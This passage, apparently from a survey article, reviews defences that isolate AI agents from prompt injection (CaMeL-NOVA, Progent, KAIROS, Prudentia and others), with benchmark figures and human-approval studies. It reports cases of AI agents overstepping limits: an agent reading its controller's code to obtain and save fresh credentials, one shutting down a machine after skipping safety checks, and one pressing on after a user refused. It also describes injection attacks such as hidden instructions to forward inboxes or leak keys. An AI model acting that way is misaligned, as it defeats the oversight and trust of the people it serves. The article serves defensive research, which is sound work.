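Foerster and colleagues' own design, CaMeL-NOVA, doesn't show the planner the screen. As in CaMeL, the planner writes a complete program before anything runs. A quarantined vision model then uses the screenshots to answer the program's queries and return the coordinates of buttons. The researchers left out CaMeL's data policies, so the design guarantees control-flow integrity but doesn't restrict where data goes.

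The planner doesn't know whether a browser is open or which page it shows, so it has to write instructions for each possibility. Foerster and colleagues tell it to follow a pattern of observing, verifying and acting. The program asks for a description of the screen, has a quarantined model compare the description with what the planner expected, and only then clicks or types. For a request to find this month's weather forecast for Manchester, a simplified plan might begin:

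```python
screen = describe_screen("Is a browser open, and on which site?")
if verify(screen, "A weather website is open"):
    box = find("the site's own search box")
    click(box)
    type_text("Manchester, GB")
elif verify(screen, "A browser is open on another page"):
    search_web("monthly forecast Manchester GB")
else:
    open_browser()
    search_web("monthly forecast Manchester GB")
```

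A real plan also checks whether the screen changed after each click, and tries another description of the button if it didn't. The plans are therefore much longer than CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, generic instructions | Screen tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

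About half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt. The branches also depend much more on what the agent finds than those in AgentDojo plans do. In CaMeL-NOVA plans, 9% of branch conditions used only values inside the plan, such as loop counters, compared with 79% in AgentDojo plans.

With three attempts at each of the same 60 tasks, the agent solved 11 with generic instructions and 35 with the new pattern's extra code. But Foerster and colleagues developed the pattern by studying successful plans on OSWorld, the benchmark they also used to test it, so it may work less well elsewhere.

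### What "up to 57%" means

OSWorld contains 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the email program Thunderbird. Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains "up to 57%" of the performance of frontier models on these tasks. They first ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a defense, with one attempt at each task, and it solved 109. They then gave those 109 tasks to CaMeL-NOVA, which used the same model to read the screen. It solved 62, or 57%, but it had five attempts at each.

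They also tested the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, both on the 60 tasks it had solved undefended and on all 339 tasks that the benchmark can check automatically. The table shows how many tasks CaMeL-NOVA solved as the number of attempts increased:

| Attempts allowed | Claude, 109 tasks | UI-TARS, 60 tasks | UI-TARS, 339 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 (28.4%) | 25 (41.7%) | 51 (15.0%) |
| 2 | 46 (42.2%) | 30 (50.0%) | 70 (20.6%) |
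| 3 | 57 (52.3%) | 35 (58.3%) | 77 (22.7%) |
| 5 | 62 (56.9%) | 39 (65.0%) | not tested |

These scores count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Foerster and colleagues call this an upper bound because it assumes that the successful plan can be identified. On a real computer, a failed attempt may also have sent a message or changed a file. With one attempt per task, as the undefended model had, the retained share is 28.4%.

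Even that comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL-NOVA. Claude probably solved some of the 109 tasks by luck and would fail a few on a second try. The selection also leaves out any tasks that only the isolated agent could solve.

However, the baseline was weak. Foerster and colleagues stopped the undefended agent after 15 steps to save time and money, and Claude scored 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps. The 109 tasks therefore include none that take Claude more than 15 steps, and a plan written without seeing the screen would probably do especially badly on these longer tasks.

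The results for UI-TARS on the full set look better, but the paper's percentages use different task counts. The undefended model's score of 24.4% includes 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as passed by default because it can't check them. Without those, the undefended model solved 60 of 339 tasks (17.7%). With isolation, CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 (15.0%) at the first attempt, nine fewer. The paper reports an improvement of "up to 19%" for small models, but this compares three attempts with isolation to one attempt without it.

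The isolated agent also had a frontier model to write its plans, while the undefended UI-TARS planned for itself. The better planner may therefore have made up for some of the performance lost to isolation. Foerster and colleagues found that the planner mattered far more than the model reading the screen. Replacing UI-TARS with Claude as the screen reader raised the five-attempt score only from 39 to 41 of the 60 tasks.

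They also built a version based on FIDES, which plans one step at a time. Its planner couldn't see the screen but could read yes/no answers about it, because without them it couldn't react to anything. This version solved 20 of the 60 tasks on the first attempt and 40 within five, about the same as CaMeL-NOVA. Planning step by step apparently helps little if the planner still can't see the screen.

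### Lower scores in later tests

Two other groups have since tested the design, under the name CaMeL-CUA, and found much larger losses. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) ran it on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. Over five runs with each of three models, it completed an average of 13.2% of tasks, compared with 55.1% for an undefended agent. Seip and colleagues tested it on 36 OSWorld tasks. It completed 8.3% of them, while the undefended agent completed 58.3%.

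Both groups were comparing CaMeL-NOVA with their own designs, so they had less reason to tune it. Choudhary and colleagues also kept GPT-5 as its planner, while the undefended agent used newer models such as Claude Opus 5. But the two tests were independent and used different tasks, and in both CaMeL-NOVA completed less than a quarter as many tasks as the undefended agent. Seip and colleagues describe a typical failure in which the agent tries to click a GitHub link that isn't clickable. An ordinary agent could look at the screen and try something else, but CaMeL-NOVA can use only the fallbacks already in its plan.

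### Steering among planned branches

CaMeL-NOVA is more exposed to branch steering than CaMeL because so many branches in its plans depend on the vision model's output. Misleading content on the screen can also make the program click in the wrong place.

How much harm this can do depends on the plan. A single wrong answer from the vision model may be enough to open the wrong page. To divert a payment, an attacker would need a plan that already includes a payment, and would have to mislead the model several times in a consistent way.

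Foerster and colleagues tried two checks on the vision model's answers. The first compared them with the page's underlying code, and the second did the same but also asked another vision model. Neither stopped the attacks reliably, and both made the agent less useful. In up to five attempts at each of 17 harmless tasks, the first check raised false alarms on four tasks and the second on three. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that a later defence, COBRA, stopped all such attacks on its own benchmark and kept 97% of utility on clean tasks.

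### Showing the planner part of the screen

Much of what an agent needs to see comes from the website itself, such as its menus, buttons and field names. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the planner see some of the page, arguing that a planner that sees none of it is less flexible.

Their system covers untrusted parts of a page with labelled boxes and shows the rest to the planner, so the planner can work one step at a time. The planner can ask a quarantined model about a hidden part and receives an answer of a restricted type, much as in FIDES. On ten websites built for the study, with ten tasks each, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it.

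Secure-CUA, Choudhary and colleagues' design, can also use text that is hidden from the planner. In their example, a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, but the review contains an instruction to paste it into the Title field instead. The planner sees the form with the review masked and writes a short program for this one action, typing the review into Description. Ordinary software inserts the review only after another model has found that field on the masked screen, so the instruction in the review can't change where the text goes.

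Seip and colleagues' design, SA-CUA, starts with the whole screen hidden and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted. It can also endorse a hidden value that matches an expectation formed only from trusted sources. For example, suppose the user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one. The planner can check the package's name against information it had before it read the post.

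The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. Ranges cover two planner models.

| Test | Undefended | CaMeL-NOVA | Partly masked screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 WebArena tasks | 55.1 | 13.2 | 53.6 (Secure-CUA) |
| 36 OSWorld tasks | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6–38.9 (SA-CUA) |
| 99 tasks on Nikolić and colleagues' test sites | 90.9–91.9 | 9.1–19.2 | 49.5–50.5 (SA-CUA) |

The results behind Secure-CUA's average varied. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA beat the undefended agent on all four websites, but in one case with Claude Opus 5 it lost 13.4 points. Choudhary and colleagues ran these tests without attacks, and their security argument depends on every piece of untrusted content being labeled correctly.

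Labelling correctly is a large part of the difficulty. Choudhary and colleagues wrote their labels by hand, whereas SA-CUA generates its own. On 160 screens that Seip and colleagues labelled by hand, SA-CUA never revealed untrusted free text, but it hid between 62% and 77% of the trusted items. Seip and colleagues also tested Nikolić and colleagues' automatic labelling on the web pages in this set. It hid only about 5% of trusted items but revealed 37–44% of the untrusted free text. In their main tests, Nikolić and colleagues assumed that website owners provide the labels, and found that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough.

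Better labels wouldn't recover every lost task. A user might ask SA-CUA to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition. If the only evidence that a laptop meets it is the seller's own description, the agent has nothing trusted to check that description against. Seip and colleagues say the agent can't complete such tasks without asking the user or giving up its guarantee.

### Replacing clicks with named functions

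Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that web tasks are more predictable than they look, and that clicks are the main obstacle to planning them ahead. They say that if every site offered a complete set of functions with known effects, an agent could plan every WebArena task in advance, and for 81% of the tasks the resulting program would run without a language model. These findings come from an analysis of the tasks, not a test of a working agent.

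Several of the same researchers then built one. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote functions by hand for four WebArena sites. Some functions call the site's programming interface, and others run a fixed script that operates the page. Their agent, Baya, writes a program with these functions and tests it on invented responses before running it on the live site. If the program fails, the planner receives a restricted error message and can revise the program up to three times.

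Across three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks. An undefended agent completed 55.1% with a browser alone and 66.7% when it could also use Baya's functions. About half of Baya's advantage over the browser-only agent therefore comes from the functions. In a separate test, none of 84 attack cases hijacked Baya. However, the design doesn't try to stop an attacker from influencing a result, such as which product the agent buys.

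Baya didn't do best in every test. On the shop's administration site with GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 78.7% of tasks, against 89.3% for the undefended agent with the same functions. Some jobs are simpler to do on the page than through a program. Reordering an item takes one click on "Reorder" once the customer has found it, but a program has to identify the order, build a new cart, fill in the addresses and submit it. Chow and colleagues also left out vague requests and tasks whose outcome they couldn't check.

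The researchers also had to write many of the functions themselves, because the forum's own programming interface covers only 33% of its tasks, and someone would have to update those functions whenever the site changed. Chow and colleagues still prefer a step-by-step agent for sites that change often, for tasks that need exploration, and for work across many sites that nobody has prepared. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly finds that complete plans suit highly structured sites and that step-by-step planning suits changing or data-dependent ones. Much of the appeal of a computer-use agent is that it can work on a site nobody has prepared for it, and Baya can't yet do that.

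## Granting access for each task instead of in advance

Nobody can list in advance everything an open-ended agent will need, and the website nobody has prepared is one example. Many people conclude that such an agent must have broad access. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) write in *KAIROS* that the value of agents "hinges on the breadth of their access".

An agent may well need to reach any of its user's files and accounts when a task calls for it, but it doesn't follow, as this argument assumes, that the agent needs ambient access, meaning access to all of them all the time. A plumber may have to enter any flat in a building but can still collect each key from the front desk. Granting an agent access for each task works only if the person or system granting it can tell what the task requires, and the agent has to make another request if it turns out to need something else.

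### The confused deputy

Computer scientists encountered this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code) at a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

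Hardy's remedy was to replace the bare file name with what operating-system researchers call a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. A user who can't write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler, so the trick fails. CaMeL's tags are also called capabilities, but they work differently.

Hempel and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent is also a confused deputy, because it works for the attacker while staying within the access it was given.

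Mark Miller and Ka-Ping Yee, who developed the capability approach further in the early 2000s, argued that people can grant access by choosing a file. On most desktop systems of that time, a program could already read every file, and picking a document in an "open" window only told it which one to open. Instead, the operating system can display the window and give the program access to only the chosen file. The user doesn't have to answer a separate security question.

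### A restaurant booking without the whole address book

Meredith Whittaker's example of an agent that books a restaurant and tells your friends shows how this could work. Suppose the user asks for a table for four on Friday and wants Ana, Ben and Chloe to know. With ambient access, the agent has the browser with all its logins, the whole contact list and the message history. With access granted for the task, the errand might go like this:

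1. An ordinary contacts program finds the three names and gives the agent three references. Each one lets the agent message one person, and none of them opens the message history.
2. The agent compares restaurants in a fresh browser session with no logins.
3. The user picks a restaurant, and that choice lets the agent submit one booking there.

If a restaurant review contains an instruction to forward the user's recent messages to a stranger, the agent can't follow it because it has no reference to the messages or the stranger. The review could still cause the agent to recommend a bad restaurant or send the friends a misleading message.

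Then Ben replies that he can't come on Friday. The agent now needs the user's free evenings, but it has no access to the calendar. It can ask the user, or the calendar program can follow a rule that shows agents free evenings but not appointments. The agent can still finish the task, and the only extra work is answering one question or writing one rule beforehand. Whittaker is right that the errand uses the contact list, but only the contacts program has to read it.

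The user named nearly everything in this example. Many requests are vaguer, so something else has to work out what the agent needs.

### Choosing the tools at the start

Tool Filter, a simple defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, leaves that decision to the model. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, the model picks the tools that the user's request is likely to need, and the agent can't use any others. For a request to summarise some emails, the model might keep only the tool that reads them. If the agent needs another tool halfway through the task, it can't get one.

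With GPT-4o, Tool Filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many of the benchmark's tasks only require reading, while the attacks require sending or changing something. But in 17% of the attack cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's. The Project X summary has this problem, since the agent must keep the send tool. Debenedetti and colleagues note that in a long conversation, an attacker could also inject an instruction for the agent to wait until it gets the right tool for a later request.

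Test results differ on how granting access for each task affects the number of tasks agents complete. In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues measured a drop from 77 to 64 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The results for each suite in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) add up to a similar drop, from 80 to 68. But *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), which uses AgentDojo's own published runs, reports completion rates of 67.1% without a defence and 69.7% with Tool Filter.

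Those last two percentages match 51 and 53 tasks out of 76, the number left without the Slack suite. Leaving out Slack makes Tool Filter look better, because it lost four or five of that suite's 21 tasks in the other two tests. On the remaining 76 tasks, the filtered agent did about equally well in all three tests, completing 49, 52 and 53. The undefended agent completed 57, 60 and 51, so Tool Filter appears to cause no loss in the third test mostly because the undefended agent did worse there.

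### Rules that a model writes for each task

Shi and colleagues' own design, Progent, sets finer limits and can change them during the task. Its policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as one that allows Slack messages only to one named person. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first version of the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads anything untrusted.

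In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list's tasks are to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the instruction misleads the model, the model may propose a rule that allows sending email.

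When the model proposes a new policy for the task, an ordinary program called an SMT solver compares it with the current one. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect immediately. If it would widen the agent's access, it needs approval, which can come from the user, from fixed rules, or from a setting that accepts or refuses every request. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

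With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that it maintained utility. In an earlier version of their paper, the agent completed 79.4% of tasks undefended and 76.3% with Progent, a loss of three tasks. Hempel and colleagues later tested Progent with GPT-4.1 and found a similar loss, from 82.7% to 78.2%, but 11.5% of attacks succeeded. In *SecureClaw*'s tests, an adapted version of Progent completed only 60.8% of tasks.

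In their main tests, Shi and colleagues always allowed non-sensitive tools that only read data and automatically approved every widening of permissions. Both choices helped Progent keep its utility. They describe automatic approval as the worst case for security, since it imitates a user who accepts everything. It is also the best case for usefulness, because the imitated user never refuses a legitimate request. The approval step therefore stopped no attacks, and the low attack rate depended on the model's requests not including dangerous permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to relying on a model this way, because nothing guarantees that the policy it writes grants only what the task needs.

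The earlier version of the Progent paper shows how much this matters. The table gives results for the Slack suite, where the undefended agent completed 95.2% of tasks and 80.0% of attacks against it succeeded. The agent used GPT-4o throughout, and only the model that managed the policy changed.

| Model managing the policy | Tasks completed: fixed policy → updated | Attack success: fixed policy → updated |
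|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.9% → 90.5% | 0% → 1.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.4% → 90.5% | 0% → 1.0% |
| o3-mini | 52.4% → 61.9% | 0% → 2.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.1% → 71.4% | 0% → 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.4% → 71.4% | 0% → 22.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9% → 81.0% | 0% → 35.2% |

A policy fixed at the start stopped every attack in this suite, but it also kept the agent from completing a quarter to almost half of the tasks it could otherwise do. Updating the policy recovered many of those tasks with every model, but with the weaker models it also gave attackers much of what they asked for. Even with GPT-4o, an injection that told the model to permit the attacker's tools raised attack success on the banking tasks from 2.8% to 12.5%.

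### Why more tools make the rules worse

Li and colleagues attribute Progent's poor results on AgentDyn to the benchmark's larger sets of tools, which average 33 per task, compared with 20 in AgentDojo. The model has to judge which tools the task will need and with what arguments, and one wrongly blocked call can end the task. Longer tasks also create more chances for such mistakes.

The extra length can't explain the whole decline. With GPT-4o, Progent kept 96% of the undefended agent's completed tasks on AgentDojo but only about an eighth of them on AgentDyn. If every step in a benchmark had the same independent chance of failing because of a bad rule, that chance would be about 1% on AgentDojo and 25% on AgentDyn, so the rules must have been much less accurate on AgentDyn. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that Progent's loss won't stay as small as it was on AgentDojo when an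 agent is connected to everything its user owns.

### Credentials that work once

Even an agent with good rules has to log in to the services it uses, and a stolen or saved password can still work after the task ends. Microsoft describes how it dealt with this problem in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, an August 2026 article by its engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal. Their product, Azure SRE Agent, investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems.

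In an early test that involved no attack, the agent's short-lived GitHub access token expired. The agent read the source code of the software that controlled it, worked out how that software logged in, and asked a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the new tokens for later use.

Microsoft has since moved the agent's commands into a small virtual machine that contains no real credentials. When a program there needs to log in, it receives a placeholder. If the agent uploads changes to one branch of a code repository, for example, the upload passes through a proxy outside the virtual machine, which checks the request and replaces the placeholder with a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works for one tool call, one destination and one operation, and then expires, so a hijacked agent that copied it could not reuse it.

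People and ordinary software decide what the agent may reach. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, whoever creates the agent selects groups of resources and gives it either read-only or fuller access to them. If a read-only agent finds midway through a task that it must change something, an administrator can authorise it to use the administrator's own permissions temporarily. Ordinary users can't give this authorisation.

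The caller's role further limits what the agent can do. Without that rule, a shared agent would have the same flaw as Hardy's compiler, and a junior employee could use it to make changes they aren't allowed to make.

However, an agent with a single-use credential can still make a bad call. In another incident, Microsoft's agent had instructions to run five safety checks before it shut down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one. The agent had the correct access, but it was wrong to shut the machine down. For now, Microsoft lets the agent read without approval, requires human approval for every change, and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard that would let low-risk changes through. The article gives no completion rates, so we don't know how many tasks the agent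 fails to complete because of this design.

### Deciding after the agent has acted

Tool Filter, Progent and Microsoft's proxy all have to decide whether to allow an action before it happens. KAIROS, designed by Hempel and colleagues, instead lets the agent act on a copy and postpones the decision until the action would become irreversible.

In the paper's example, an agent sets up a code project by following an online guide. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so blocking them all would break legitimate work. KAIROS lets the agent install the hook in a temporary copy of the files and continue. When the hook runs and tries to send out a secret key, a fixed policy stops it. A second model, which reviews uncertain actions, now has evidence of what the hook was for and discards the hook.

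With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, adding KAIROS raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 82.7% to 85.1% and cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. When KAIROS refused every uncertain action instead of holding it, the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, the agent completed 53.3% of tasks without a defense and 51.7% with KAIROS.

Under attack, though, the agent with KAIROS scored 37.1% on AgentDyn, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, because later steps often depended on actions that KAIROS was still holding. The reviewing model also reads untrusted text and can be fooled. An attacker who repeatedly rewrote the injections succeeded in 8.8% of cases, mostly on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. So KAIROS keeps broad access useful by relying on a model's judgement where a strict policy would refuse.

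### Looking for something forgotten

Sometimes nobody can tell beforehand what a task will require. Suppose a user remembers seeing the date when the boiler's warranty ends, but not which document or email it was in. The user can't choose the file, and a model can't work out from the request which folder to open, so the agent has to be able to search everything.

The agent only has to read, though, and only until it finds the date. If it can't send or change anything during the search, a hostile file might make it report the wrong date but couldn't make it leak the other files. The answer would have to be plain text, because an image address in it could leak data, as happened with the ChatGPT app. Tool Filter suits this request, since the model would keep the search and reading tools and drop the rest. Progent's main tests allowed most reading for every task, so they don't show how much less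 useful agents would be if reading were restricted too.

Ordinary software could also do the searching. A search program with access to every file could return a list of titles and give the agent whichever document the user picks. If recognising the right one takes careful reading, a quarantined model could examine each file and return yes or no.

The task becomes harder to secure if the agent must also send the warranty to a repair company, because it then needs both broad read access and the ability to send data out. The system could split the work between two agents. The first would search for the warranty, the user would confirm the document, and the second, which had read nothing else, would send it. This adds one confirmation, and it works because the user can distinguish finding the document from sending it.

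A request to go through all one's files and deal with anything forgotten can't be split so neatly, since any file might require any action. Access limited to that task would be nearly as broad as ambient access. An agent that watches for problems around the clock is similarly hard to limit, because its task never ends and its access never expires. But even that agent can have standing permission to read without standing permission to act. Under Microsoft's current rules, an agent can start investigating a fault at night with nobody present, but it waits for a person before it changes anything.

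## Counting human approvals in the comparison

Many agents with no isolation design also wait for a person's approval before they act. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor can make read-only tool calls by itself but needs the user's approval for others.

Benchmarks usually leave out the time spent waiting for human approval. In AgentDojo, an undefended agent's payments and messages all go through immediately, as if a user had approved them, while an isolated agent's call fails if it breaks a policy, because nobody is there to approve it. This is why Kolluri and colleagues consider the undefended agent an unfair baseline.

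### Completion with at most k approvals

They propose two measures. HITL load (for "human in the loop") is the total number of approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. TCR@k is the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task:

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with *v* ≤ *k*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *v* is the number of approvals a given task needed. TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes without any human approvals, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with no limit on approvals.

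An undefended agent needs approval for every consequential call, because it has no reliable way to tell which ones are safe. An isolated agent needs approval only for calls that break a policy. Take five invented tasks:

| Task | Undefended agent | Isolated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Count today's appointments | Completed, 0 approvals | Completed, 0 approvals |
| Send the manager a summary | Completed, 1 | Completed, 0 |
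| Book a room and invite the team | Completed, 2 | Completed, 0 |
| Pay the bill in a file | Completed, 1 | Completed, 1 |
| Do three things on a list | Completed, 3 | Failed |

The undefended agent's TCR@0 is 1/5, or 20%. Its TCR rises to 60% with one approval, 80% with two and 100% with three. The isolated agent's TCR is 60% with no approvals and 80% with one or more. If nobody can answer questions, the isolated agent is therefore 40 points ahead, and if someone can answer all of them, it is 20 points behind. A conventional benchmark would compare the isolated agent's 60% with the undefended agent's 100% and report a loss of 40 points.

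The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is seven for the undefended agent and one for the isolated agent. Part of that reduction comes from the isolated agent failing the last task, so the load is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

### How Prudentia avoids questions

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, adds the policies to the planner's tool descriptions and shows the planner the current label of its context. Before the planner opens a hidden piece of untrusted text, it is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the text, and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards.

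If none of those calls is consequential, the planner can open the text without human approval. In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted a count and summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The planner would only have to report back after reading the calendar entries and the email, so it opened them and finished the task with no approvals.

If consequential calls will follow, the planner can ask the user to endorse the text. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential call. If the planner opens the email without asking, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can make the ten calls without asking again.

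Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification, the equivalent decision for secrets. They prefer to ask a person about each call, because whether private information should be shared depends heavily on the situation.

All of this works through the planner's instructions and tools, and the policy checks are the same as in FIDES. A bad choice by the planner can therefore waste the user's time or make the task fail, but it can't skip a required approval.

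### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed as the limit on approvals rises, averaged over five runs without attacks. The researchers counted the calls that would need approval and assumed that a person would grant it, rather than having people answer the requests.

| Model and agent | 0 approvals | At most 1 | At most 2 | No limit | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
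| o3-mini, undefended | 24.3 | 54.4 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, FIDES | 50.1 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 64.3 | 18.8 |
| o3-mini, Prudentia | 59.1 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 69.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini, undefended | 32.8 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 48.6 |
| o4-mini, FIDES | 53.2 | 68.5 | 71.3 | 75.7 | 36.8 |
| o4-mini, Prudentia | 59.4 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5, undefended | 35.1 | 63.2 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 57.1 | 72.7 | 73.7 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
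| GPT-5, Prudentia | 72.7 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

The paper's main claims are that Prudentia completes up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without approvals and reduces the HITL load by a factor of up to 1.9. The first figure, a difference of nine percentage points, comes from o3-mini, and the second comes from o4-mini.

The GPT-5 results, which appear only in an appendix, are much better. With no approvals at all, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks, about the same as the undefended agent with unlimited approvals (72.3%). So in this test the loss disappears even under the comparison that Kolluri and colleagues call unfair. But they used Costa and colleagues' policies, which don't check whether an account number or address is trustworthy.

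Prudentia doesn't always help. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and its HITL load was about three times as high (23.8 against 7.8).

AgentDojo's tasks are also too short for approvals to be much of a burden. The undefended GPT-5 agent needed 52 approvals for about 70 completed tasks, or less than one per task. The count leaves out failed tasks, and in most of those the agent kept requesting blocked actions. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a user would soon give up on such a run, but the user would still have seen some of the requests.

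The second benchmark, WASP, tests browser agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit. In each of its 84 cases, the agent has to comment on or upvote a post on a page that contains an attack. Prudentia needed no approvals with any of four models, and no attack diverted it. The undefended agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per case, and attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases.

The zero approvals are less impressive because these tasks never require the planner to read the untrusted text. The undefended agent's count is high partly because the researchers treated every click and keystroke as consequential, and few people would use a browser agent that asked for approval of each one.

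### Users who have switched approvals off

The fairness argument depends on agents asking people for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it examined about agents and files. Some users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

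Others have a model make the decision. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most approval prompts in Claude Code with an automated check by default on several of its plans. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that the only alternative to constant approval in commercial agents is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

For someone who approves everything automatically, the conventional comparison correctly measures lost usefulness. Their undefended agent already completes as many tasks as it would with unlimited approvals, and it never interrupts them. Moving to FIDES with GPT-5 would lower their task completion by about 15 points if they still refused to answer questions, and moving to Prudentia would not lower it. They would gain protection, which their approvals don't currently provide.

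People who do want to be asked may still face more approvals than the HITL load suggests. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that policy checks can replace approval only as a defence against attacks. An agent that misunderstands its user can delete the wrong file even when everything in its context is trusted, so a careful user might still want to approve deletions.

### How carefully people check

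Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any consequential call that came from a prompt injection. Anthropic tested something close to this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

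The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison agrees that the check is better than constant questions, but points out it would still have let 11% through.

A clearly dangerous command is easier for a user to refuse than a harmful action that looks ordinary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

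They had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
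| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better prompts helped a lot, although the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer. Real users see far fewer malicious requests than these volunteers did, and probably pay less attention.

An isolation design already records where data came from, so it could supply the evidence for such a prompt. Kolluri and colleagues suggest this but leave designing the prompts to future work.

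People might also answer more carefully when they are asked fewer questions, as the decline during Anthropic's sessions suggests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence against this. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They answered an average of 10.9 questions instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the seven.

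Participants in the second group had approved most of the excessive actions that got through. They approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the first group. The comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which questions people saw, and Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the second group. The excessive actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, also weren't attacks. Still, a designer can't assume that people who get fewer questions will consider each one more carefully.

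Even a careful refusal may not stop an agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches.

### What one endorsement gives away

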